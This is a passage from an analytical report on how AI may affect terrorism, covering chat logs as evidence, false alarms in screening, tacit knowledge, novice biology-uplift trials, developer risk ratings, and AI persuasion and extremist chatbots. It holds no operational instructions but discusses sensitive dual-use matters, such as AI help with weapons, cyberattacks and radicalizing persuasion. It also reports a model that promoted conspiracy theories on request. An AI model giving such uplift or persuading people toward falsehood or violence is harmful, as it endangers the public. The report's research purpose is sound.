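These requests are not limited to terrorism, and the table leaves out reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. The company does count its reports about child sexual exploitation, and it made 126,597 of them to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. A similar count of referrals over violence, including how many involved extremists, would make it much easier to judge whether providers are replacing human informants.

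### Conversations as evidence

A plotter who asks a commercial chatbot for advice can leave a written record of the questions and answers, whereas asking another person may leave only that person's memory. In the Florida case, detectives compared the chat logs with messages the man had sent to his former girlfriend, and the logs became key evidence for his arrest.

Prosecutors have also cited chatbot use in a terrorism case. CSIS describes a May 2026 Indian charge sheet about a bombing in Delhi the previous November. It reportedly alleges that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a weapon. A charge sheet is only an accusation, and the reported allegation doesn't distinguish ChatGPT's contribution from YouTube's.

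A record preserves someone's exact words and, unlike an informant's account, can't be changed by intimidation. An informant can ask what the person meant, learn who else is involved and keep reporting as the plan changes. Dark fiction or an angry fantasy may also read like a plan, but someone who knows the writer might see at once that it isn't one.

### What AI does for investigators

AI also helps the people looking for plotters. CSIS describes systems that transcribe phone calls, translate the transcripts and score them for signs of a threat. Others analyze financial transactions, search social media or connect scattered datasets. The same tools can sort seized phones and papers, where a lead may be worthless by the time a human translator reaches it.

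Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, held workshops with 43 experts on online harms, including violent extremism. The participants expected AI to help attackers outpace existing defenses at first and then to make better defenses possible, including by helping with investigations. The workshops did not measure what the tools have achieved.

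Dahl argues that police stop most plots when they obtain precise information about particular people. Failure to "connect the dots" of information the authorities already had, which many people blamed for the attacks of September 11, 2001, is therefore usually the wrong diagnosis. If so, better analysis of huge datasets will uncover few unknown plotters by itself. AI should be more useful for helping investigators check tips quickly.

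Handling tips was already a bottleneck for American police in 2011. Strom and colleagues interviewed officials and found that agencies had no systematic way to review reports of suspicious activity and tended to pass a report upward if it raised any suspicion. They recommended automated searches of emergency calls and other police records. Current AI can do far more with such text than the software of that time, but police still have to decide which results to investigate.

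### False alarms

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it searches a whole population for something rare. Suppose a system flags 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The table shows the results for a population of 50 million and for 1,000 people already reported to the police. All the numbers are invented.

| | Whole population | People already reported |
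|---|---|---|
| People checked | 50,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual plotters | 100 | 50 |
| Plotters flagged | 99 | About 50 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 500,000 | About 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are plotters | 0.02% | 84% |

One person spending ten minutes on each case would need about 42 working years to review everyone flagged in the population. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would still flag about 5,000 innocent people along with the 99 plotters. The same system works well on the people already reported because plotters are much more common among them.

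AI companies have to look for a few dangerous users among hundreds of millions. Human review removes many false alarms, but reviewers can also make mistakes. After a missed case such as Tumbler Ridge, a company has a strong reason to report more people. Doing so will probably catch some attackers whom the old criteria missed, but also send more harmless users to the police. Huxiu also says that people who need help may stop talking openly if they fear being reported.

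Government systems can do more harm, because a wrong result may lead to a search or a refusal at the border. CSIS warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when the evidence is weak. It also notes that governments may accept weaker evidence against non-citizens entering a country than in a criminal case against a citizen.

False alarms could reduce the number of plots the police discover. Strom and colleagues found that about 40 percent of foiled plots came to light through tips from the public and informants, and they warned that racial, religious or ideological profiling endangers the trust those tips depend on. If a screening system wrongly flagged mainly people from one community, the police might lose more leads than the system produced.

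## Skilled people and experience with weapons

A group that keeps informants out still has to find people who can do the work, and few recruits already have the skills. The political scientist Michael Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain studying how Islamist militants learn. He interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. He described the findings in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010).

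### Why instructions are not competence

Kenney uses the Greek words techne and métis for two kinds of knowledge. Techne is technical knowledge that someone can write down as a series of small, explicit steps. It is the same everywhere, so a recruit can learn it from a manual or an instructor. Métis is practical skill that people develop gradually by doing the work themselves, and is close to what other researchers call tacit knowledge.

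Métis also depends on the place. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally planned for them to be pilots. In California they needed help to rent an apartment, and they failed to learn English or finish flight school. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in a Western country.

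Formal education does not replace this kind of skill. In 2007, a plot involving medical doctors failed in London and Glasgow. Two years earlier, four men whom Kenney describes as petty criminals had killed 52 people in London. Two of the four had trained in Pakistan, so instruction may explain part of the difference. Kenney also compared a few famous cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find a skill that the successful attackers had and the others lacked.

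Practicing in secret is hard because any session may alert neighbors or the police. Kenney found that some courses put off live practice until the last day. This lowers the risk of detection but leaves students with little hands-on experience. Inexperienced people then make mistakes, which the police can also notice. The security-efficiency trade-off therefore limits a group's skill as well as its communication.

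Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) challenged the common belief that terrorists could train online without camps or practical experience. VOX-Pol's *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, a history of terrorist training, agrees that much of the early online material was technically imperfect, but adds that the internet served partly as a school in several high-profile attacks. Both can be true if simple attacks require little métis, the practical skill that comes from experience. Kenney was also writing about manuals and websites, which give every reader the same text and can't answer questions.

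### Camps, wars and allies

Training camps let recruits practice where the police can't reach them. According to Reason magazine, the political scientist David Benson listed al-Qaeda's attacks from 1995 to 2011 and found that casualties fell steeply after the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa and the September 11 attacks, even as the internet spread. He attributes most of the fall to the group's loss of safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, which online instruction could not replace.

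The argument is plausible for Afghanistan, but al-Qaeda left Sudan in 1996, before either attack. When al-Qaeda lost its Afghan camps, it also lost leaders, money and freedom of movement. Almost any period after two such exceptional attacks would look like a decline.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that people in conflict zones also gain practical knowledge of how to use weapons under real conditions, which AI tools do not provide. They cite research by Hegghammer, which found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home to take part in a plot, but that plots involving these veterans were more likely to cause deaths. Combat experience may explain the difference, or people who return from a war still wanting to attack may be unusually committed.

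Groups can also learn to build or use drones without help from experienced outsiders. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before reports emerged that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. Ukraine reportedly sent about 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria, but that group had been making its own drones since 2019, and according to the same reporting, the aid played only a modest role.

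A group without a camp or a war can try to learn from an ally. *Allying to Kill* (Horowitz and Potter, 2014) found that alliances increase a group's ability to carry out deadly attacks, and that ties to the strongest, best-connected organizations helped more than many weaker ties. *Why Terrorist Actors Cooperate*, from Political Violence at a Glance, reports that cooperation also helps groups survive longer and adopt innovations. Strong groups are choosy, so some of the apparent benefit may come from their picking partners that were already improving.

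Despite these benefits, cooperation is rare. Bacon (2017), in *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances*, reports 417 cases of cooperation among 81,799 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2007, or about one in 200. A count of attacks presumably misses help such as training. Bacon cites three explanations from Edward Mickolus, an early compiler of terrorism data: agreements take resources, groups quarrel over ideology and personalities, and every ally adds people who know what a group is doing. An AI system avoids most of these problems. It can supply the technical knowledge (techne) an ally would have taught, but not the ally's experienced people, weapons or camp.

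Groups can also learn from their own failures. In *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020) argue that terrorists often bungle a new technology at first and then master it quickly, so a botched attack may be part of learning to use it. But a small cell may not survive long enough after a failure to learn from it.

### Education and attackers' performance

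Economists call the skills and knowledge people bring to their work "human capital". In *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, Benmelech and Berrebi (2007) tried to measure its value to militant groups. They used Israeli security service records on 148 Palestinian suicide bombers from 2000 to 2005, with age and education as rough measures of ability.

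Of the 148 attackers, 42 failed, including those who were stopped in time. Those who failed were 18.8 years old on average, and 7 percent had gone beyond high school, compared with 22.0 years and 23 percent for the others. In the study's statistical models, each extra year of age was associated with a four to five percentage point lower chance of failure, and higher education with a 15 to 16 point lower chance. The organizations also tended to give older and better-educated attackers the missions that the researchers ranked as more important.

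The result for education rests on small numbers, since 7 percent of 42 is three people. Groups may also have prepared their older recruits more carefully. The researchers counted people who panicked or backed out as failures, so older recruits may have done better partly because they kept their nerve. AI can give a 19-year-old many of the facts a graduate would know, but the graduates' advantage may not have come from knowing more facts.

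Across the study's whole sample, 18 percent of attackers had gone beyond high school, compared with 8 percent of the Palestinian population. An earlier study by Berrebi put the attackers' share at 55 percent, but it left out those who failed. Research that examines only successful attacks tends to overstate how skilled militants are.

### How far AI can replace an expert

Unlike a manual, AI can suggest what might have gone wrong and respond when the first suggestion fails, which is a large part of an instructor's job. Former Boko Haram members said they used AI this way on faulty weapons. According to CSIS, one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is that it lets people with less training do work once reserved for experts.

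AI might also make a group less dependent on one person. The arrest of the only member who understands a technical subject can set a group back for years. If other members could get answers from a model, the expert's arrest or a quarrel with the expert would harm the group less.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI combines the flexibility of human guidance with the security of working alone. They expect this to increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and the share that succeed. They hold this view with moderate confidence and stress that they estimate the direction of change, not its size.

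There is little public evidence that AI has replaced an expert. GAO's investigators obtained feasible plans but did not carry them out, and the charge sheet in the Delhi bombing case reportedly names YouTube as well as ChatGPT.

Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that not knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only thing holding a group back. Members also need a place to work and materials, which they have to get without alerting a seller or the police. They need practice, which AI can make more productive but can't do for them. According to CSIS, many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics, none of which AI can eliminate. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers somewhat more competent but to lead to few additional sophisticated attacks.

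Beginners are also the least able to notice when AI advice is wrong, and this affects which groups gain most from it. AI mainly helps groups with no skilled members if it substitutes for skill, but it increases the advantage of groups that already have experts if it works best for skilled users.

Many groups don't need rare skills. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A shortage of experts is a bottleneck mainly for groups that want to attempt something harder than usual, or whose usual methods have stopped working.

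### Cyberattacks as a test

Cyberattacks avoid most of the other obstacles because the attackers need no dangerous materials, can practice on their own computers and never have to face a victim. AI also writes software very well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a lack of skill has kept terrorists from destructive hacking, that obstacle should be shrinking.

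There is little sign of change so far. Glazzard and colleagues, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026, knew of no destructive cyberattack that anyone could confidently attribute to terrorists. Such attacks are difficult to attribute, and a claim of responsibility proves little. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took the French television network TV5Monde off the air, but French investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers.

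Hamas may be an exception. In November 2024 the security company Check Point linked data-wiping software aimed at Israeli organizations to hackers it considered affiliated with Hamas. That affiliation would not prove that Hamas ordered the attacks. Hamas had also governed a territory for years, so the case is weak evidence of what a small cell could do.

Motive may explain this record better than a lack of skill does. Terrorists want to frighten people, and a bombing is usually more frightening than a broken computer network. Criminals have a clearer motive for hacking, but Glazzard and colleagues report that even criminals' adoption of generative AI had not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime world.

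The article also appeared four months before GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show what extremists will do with models that capable. If destructive attacks by extremists became common over the next few years, that would be good evidence that skill had been the bottleneck. If they remained rare, that would be harder to interpret, because either safeguards or a lack of interest could explain it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

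In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo had many things that other groups lack: thousands of followers, a great deal of money, its own land, and legal status as a religion, which made the police reluctant to investigate it. It also recruited young graduates in science and medicine. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

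Court records and later interviews with imprisoned members suggest that much of the difficulty came from how the sect was organized. To keep the weapons work secret, the sect confined it to a small circle, who couldn't ask outside specialists for advice or draw freely on other members. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, had near-total authority, and people had good reason not to bring him bad news. He gave important posts to devoted followers, some of whom were poorly suited to them.

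The leaders were also in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and they ordered the subway attack at only a few days' notice. Police raided the sect's compounds two days after the attack and later arrested the few people its technical work depended on.

AI might have helped with some of these problems. Members could have asked a model questions they dared not ask a professor, and losing one scientist might have mattered less. But a leader who ignores unwelcome advice from scientists can also ignore it from a chatbot, and AI would not have stopped an approaching raid. It might even have made the group rush more by leading its leaders to believe that the work was nearly finished.

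Aum's poor management is only partly reassuring, because the sect killed people despite it. Aum also had trained scientists, money and years of relative freedom, a combination few violent extremist organizations have had. Organizations without trained scientists would need the most help from AI.

### Trials with novices

Several studies have tested whether AI can make up for missing expertise in biology. The two earliest, by OpenAI and RAND, tested written answers and plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarizes both. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which the research organization Active Site had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the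 summer of 2025.

| Study | Kind of work | Result with AI compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 100 people | Written answers | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND | Written plans | No statistically significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, novices | On a computer | 4.16 times more accurate |
| Active Site, 153 novices | Hands-on laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |

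The contrast between the last two rows fits Kenney's distinction. AI greatly improved novices' performance on problems that people can solve with words and data, but it made no significant difference to whether they could finish the practical work. The novices in the computer study sometimes outperformed experts, but they did worse than the AI models alone, which suggests that the novices sometimes limited the results.

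A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial wrote an account of it, published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. The result surprised most of the specialists and professional forecasters who had made predictions, and several of them lowered their estimates of the risk. Their expectations had some basis, since one leading model had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties.

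But the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Four of the 77 people with AI finished, compared with five of the 76 without it. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and many participants were probably still learning how to use the models.

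*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, disputes that a lack of hand skills explains the whole result. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis implied that 56 people had started the practical work on a sound basis and that 12 of them, or 21 percent, had succeeded. The team found from the notebooks that only 29 had started on a sound basis. If all 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate was 41 percent.

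Frequent wrong advice from the models was partly to blame. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41 percent figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who avoided the early mistakes, most of whom still failed, may have been more capable than the others.

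A small improvement in a model's accuracy on single questions could make a large difference to the parts of a long task that depend on its advice. Suppose a task involves ten decisions, a single wrong one ruins it, and the user always follows the model's advice. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the user gets all ten decisions right 35 percent of the time. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, the user gets all ten right 90 percent of the time.

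SecureBio's scientists also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so people who work on biosecurity risk relying too much on inexperience as a barrier. But most people learn these skills in a legal laboratory, with supervisors and proper equipment that someone working in secret does not have.

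Trials with novices are also a poor model of an organization like Aum, which had trained scientists. METR calls for trials with experts but warns that they will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Anthropic has run a written test with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans did not seem fully workable to the graders. This suggests that AI can help skilled people too, at least to write plans.

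### What developers say about chemical and biological risk

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. At the higher level, it could do much of the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic has become more worried about its models in a short time. According to WDBO, the company says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. In June 2026 it placed Claude Mythos 5 at the lower level. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

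In September 2026 Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept its existing biological safeguards. The two judgments may not be strictly comparable, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had changed the threshold for new weapons in August.

These ratings are consistent with the laboratory trial. The trial tested models from mid-2025 and measured what novices finished in eight weeks, whereas the ratings are precautionary judgments about what newer models could contribute. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 when it began treating its most capable systems as High risk for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, without definite proof that they could help a novice cause severe harm.

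Developers judge their own products, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated test it could find for the higher level dated from May 2026. A company might understate the danger to release a model, or overstate it because a dangerous model sounds impressive. Outside tests would help guard against both.

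Companies also decide who gets the most capable version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos. This arrangement cannot cover open-weight models, and CSIS thinks the newest of these are probably not far behind the large companies' models.

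## Propaganda and recruitment

A group that lacks skilled people can try to recruit some, which requires producing propaganda, getting people to see it, persuading some of them, and turning a few of those into reliable members. AI has clearly made propaganda cheaper to produce, but its effect on the other three steps is much less certain.

### Making material

Before AI, a group had to find writers, designers, video editors and translators willing to work for it. *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024) quotes Lakomy, who described the shortage of skilled media workers as one of the most important bottlenecks in terrorist communication. Baele and Brace think one person with AI can now produce a whole magazine, including the articles and pictures, within a day. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds that in 2014 and 2015 the Islamic State needed translators, or affiliates who knew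 the right languages, to reach foreign audiences, whereas supporters can now use a chatbot.

AI-written propaganda can also look genuine. Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024), in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, asked leading experts to judge AI-written paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and posts in the style of forums for incels, a misogynist online subculture. The experts gave them high scores for credibility, and the models of the time were much weaker than today's. But credible text isn't necessarily persuasive, since even genuine extremist propaganda presumably leaves most of its readers unmoved.

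Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that Islamic State supporters started making images with AI around 2023. In March 2024, after the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, a supporter posted a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. A supporter of the Afghan branch released similar bulletins that May to claim attacks in Afghanistan. Supporters have also used AI to make chants and translate texts, and the group's official media appear to have used it for pictures and translation. Al-Qaeda's supporters have shared AI-made posters and fake news videos, but Wells found only isolated examples.

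The far right has used AI images more widely, including in campaigns against immigration in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. During and after riots in Dublin in November 2023, far-right accounts shared heroic AI-generated pictures of Irishmen. The pictures were so obviously artificial that Baele and Brace think they were meant to raise morale rather than to deceive. But AI content appeared in only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

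Wells saw little evidence of a surge in extremist material by September 2025 and noted that AI news presenters had not become routine. Wells thinks it unlikely that platforms were removing AI-made material before researchers saw it, because the same platforms struggle to remove ordinary extremist material. More likely, groups weren't making much. Image and video tools have improved a lot since then, so the volume may have grown. But in 2026, Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had brought the Islamic State a larger audience or more recruits.

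### The cost of seeming fake

Groups may hold back from using AI because of the "legitimacy hazard", the risk of losing their followers' respect by using it. Baele and Brace also warn of "authenticity depletion", in which a group that relies heavily on synthetic material comes to seem hollow, even to followers who care little about religious or intellectual authority. Glazzard and colleagues, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, find the two hard to tell apart, and a group that suffered one would probably suffer the other. A third drawback, the lower quality of unchecked output, should matter less as models improve.

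The bulletin on the Moscow attack started a dispute among Islamic State supporters over whether they could justify using tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos they blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on creating likenesses of living beings. In June 2025, the Afghan branch's magazine *Voice of Khorasan* declared that using AI was a personal religious duty. It soon withdrew the ruling as a mistake, which some researchers attribute to ridicule from other jihadists.

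However, the magazine left the rest of the article in place, and a detection tool rated one passage of it as entirely AI-written. Such tools make mistakes, but if this rating was correct, the editors were willing to let AI write part of an official publication on responsible AI use.

The hazard therefore seems to affect what groups use AI for more than whether they use it. Baele and Brace expected the Islamic State not to use AI for religious rulings and poetry but to use it for magazines and supporters' social media posts, which is roughly what has happened. They also expect groups losing ground to take more risks with their reputations.

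### Getting it seen

Producing more propaganda doesn't give people more time to look at it. Glazzard and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that when information is abundant, attention is scarce. Advertisers, entertainers, governments and rival extremists also have these AI tools, so a group that doubles its output may only keep the share of attention it already had.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100,000 people see a group's material in a year, one in 1,000 of them becomes a sympathizer, and one in 50 sympathizers becomes a dependable member. The group gains two members that year. If AI lets it publish ten times as much but its audience grows by only a tenth, it can expect to gain 2.2 members a year. A large increase in production could therefore have only a small effect on recruitment.

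Platforms limit distribution too. They remove known extremist material by comparing uploads with a shared database of digital fingerprints, which in early 2024 covered about 408,000 images, videos and texts, according to Kelley and colleagues. New material requires other methods, such as human reviewers and software that classifies content. Experts in the workshops said that moderation was already short of resources and that AI was adding to the load. This gives extremists a real but limited advantage. When a platform bans an account, the group also loses the followers it had there, and AI can't replace followers as easily as posts.

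AI can make a forum look busier than it is. In 2022 the developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a racist message board and had it post there automatically. The model added tens of thousands of messages, and users took a long time to work out why the board seemed so popular. Those users were already on the board, so the case doesn't show that fake activity attracts recruits.

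A campaign for the Islamist preacher Muhammad Qasim reached much further. It used AI to fake endorsements from well-known clerics, and its three most common hashtags drew over 540 million views on TikTok. That figure counts views, not people, and it isn't limited to videos made with AI. Fake accounts also helped spread the campaign. Baele and Brace think the campaign lost legitimacy in gaining that reach.

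AI agents could make such campaigns cheaper by running large numbers of accounts. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, said in July 2025 that extremists using AI to create tens of thousands of accounts was "not so far away". Broekaert and Clarke consider such networks highly likely but note that platforms have become good at identifying them.

### What Islamic State propaganda achieved

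The Islamic State's campaign of the mid-2010s is probably the best test of what extremist propaganda can do, because it was large and researchers could follow its audience on Twitter. Mitts, Phillips and Walter (2022) found in *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* that it increased online support for the group. Some of the propaganda backfired, though. According to Columbia Magazine's *How ISIS Really Recruits its Members*, Mitts's team compared people's enthusiasm for the group before and after they encountered certain posts, and found that videos of beheadings and other atrocities were unpopular with all but the most fanatical supporters.

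By contrast, a nationally representative survey found that social media did not create sympathy for the Islamic State, according to American University's *How ISIS Propaganda Influences Public Sympathy*. The researchers think social media has the most influence as an echo chamber, after a personal acquaintance has drawn someone in. The two findings are compatible, since Mitts's team studied people already paying attention to the group. A national survey also contains few committed extremists, so it could miss an effect on this small but most important group.

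Neither study measured violence. In September 2014 ISIS's chief propagandist, Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, called on followers to carry out attacks, and by the end of December at least five had taken place in the United States, Canada, France and Australia. ISIS also regularly threatened Rome, but as of 2022 it had inspired no attack there, according to Political Violence At Glance's *The Links Between ISIS Propaganda and Terrorist Attacks* (2022). In the research behind that post, Cremin and Popescu found that propaganda predicted attacks only where ISIS had earlier denounced the target country for airstrikes.

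This doesn't show that the propaganda caused the attacks. Airstrikes give propagandists material, but they also give sympathizers a grievance, so some of the attackers might have acted without the propaganda. If the grievance was a major cause of the attacks, AI-made propaganda would achieve little where no such grievance exists.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers can't ethically try to recruit people to a violent organization, so they test AI persuasion on ordinary politics and conspiracy theories. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model that tried to change their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026), by a related team, tested whether a conversation could persuade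 people to sign a real petition with their name and email address.

Two American studies dealt with conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used AI to argue against theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

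| Experiment | Participants | Outcome | Average effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 | Agreement with a political position | Up 9.4 points |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | 14,779 in two studies | Share who signed a petition | Up 12.8 and 19.7 points |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | 1,092 in the first of four studies | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Up 13.6 or down 12.1 points |
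| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | 1,042 in the Kirk study | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Down 7.5 points |

Conversations with an AI, which averaged seven to nine minutes in the British studies, had large effects on people's opinions for their length. Talking to an AI changed people's opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message it had written. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later, so a shift of ten points would shrink to about four. An AI designed to be as persuasive as possible could move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points.

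Tailoring the argument to the individual, by contrast, added less than one point. Broekaert and Clarke think the Islamic State is highly likely to try targeting very small audiences with AI, and they cite other studies in which this worked. The British results suggest that the Islamic State would gain little from such targeting, at least when the AI knows only someone's background and stated opinions. Targeting could still help a group find receptive people, which the experiment didn't test.

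A standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as a version without safeguards, but the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants in the first study believed the theory less than they had at the start, but someone whom an extremist group has persuaded may never have such a conversation.

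Companies can't control all of this, because the British team also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

### From an opinion to an attack

None of this establishes that AI can recruit people to violence. A nine-point shift on a question about taxes or housing moves someone from one acceptable opinion toward another, whereas joining a violent organization means risking prison or death, being willing to kill, and often cutting off friends and family.

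Opinions are a poor guide even to much smaller acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 versions of their AI conversations and found no correlation between how much a version changed people's support for a petition and how much it increased signing. In Costello's experiments, AI that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards.

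The effects also seem to have been smaller when the act took more effort. In the first petition study, participants could raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those the AI had tried to persuade clicked only 2.3 more times on average. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. People also gave the cause only eight pence more. Clicks, pence and signatures are hard to compare, so this is only a hint that the results may not extend to acts that carry a prison sentence.

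The study of the Kirk killing measured support for political violence directly. Talking with the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories but did not change support for violence, which averaged about 12 both in that group and among people who had discussed something unrelated. Support was already so low that it had little room to fall, so the result provides little evidence about whether a different AI could raise it.

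An average may also not show effects on a few unusual people. Suppose one person in 100,000 would join a violent group in a given year, and AI propaganda doubled this rate. Researchers would need more than two million people in each half of an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. In a sample of 77,000, they would expect fewer than two people to join even at the doubled rate. The existing experiments can therefore neither demonstrate nor rule out such an effect.

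Less reassuringly, they also found that AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. If the same is true of extremism, AI might convert few opponents but push some sympathizers to act, and these are the people an extremist group most wants to reach.

### Chatbots as recruiters

Mass propaganda can't answer a reader's doubts. A human recruiter can, but only for a few people. The recruiter has limited time, speaks only so many languages, and may be talking to an undercover officer. A chatbot could hold thousands of conversations at once and keep each one going for months. Baele lists this kind of sustained personal dialogue among the reasons for alarm about AI and extremism, and cites a prediction by Mantello, Ho and Podoletz that chatbots "will play a dominant role in online radicalization".

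A chatbot that feels like a friend might draw someone into extremism as a personal acquaintance would, which weakens the usual reply that people radicalize through relationships. Wells notes that young people increasingly turn to AI for companionship and emotional support. People who warn of this danger often cite Jaswant Singh Chail, who talked with a companion chatbot about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, although no extremist group had set up that chatbot to recruit him.

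Users of the message board 4chan turned an open-weight model into an antisemitic chatbot. The Islamic State has long used automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram to spread material and connect supporters, but many of these accounts follow fixed rules and can't hold a real conversation. Broekaert and Clarke think more capable ones are plausible and increasingly likely.

Glazzard and colleagues reply that nobody has shown how to automate radicalization, a messy process that varies from person to person and depends on social ties. But the lack of evidence so far is a weaker argument about chatbots than about leaflets or videos, because chatbots that people treat as companions are so new.

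Getting people's attention is a more solid obstacle. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid, and both British teams doubt that people would volunteer for such conversations in everyday life. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main bottleneck in AI persuasion. Anyone who chooses to talk to an extremist chatbot for months is probably already partway to extremism. The chatbot could still do harm by keeping that person committed when they might otherwise have lost interest. An extremist chatbot would also have to be easy to find, so the police could find and study it too.

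It is unclear how months of conversation with a chatbot would affect people. The effect of one chat fades substantially within a month. Daily chats could keep renewing it, but people might also get bored or notice that the chatbot always steers them the same way. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, a 2026 simulation, AI agents tried to persuade other AI agents, and the targets' support for violent protest rose slightly above the comparison group's only after about ten turns. This is very weak evidence about how the length of a conversation affects people, because AI agents have no friends to lose and no fear of prison.

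### Finding dependable members

A secret group gains little from a sympathizer until it knows the person can keep quiet, follow instructions and do something useful. Groups have often relied on existing relationships to judge this, as the Indonesian networks did.

AI could handle the first conversations with applicants and sort the serious ones from the rest. It is less suited to deciding whom to trust, because an informant can give the right answers, perhaps with help from another AI. As fake identities become easier to create, groups may become more suspicious of people they know only online.

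More applicants can therefore be a burden. Suppose a group has time to check five people a year. If better propaganda raises the number of applicants from 20 to 200, the group still gains at most five members and has to turn away many more people who know something about it. If it admits 50 people instead of five, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of informing, the chance that at least one informs rises from 14 to 78 percent.

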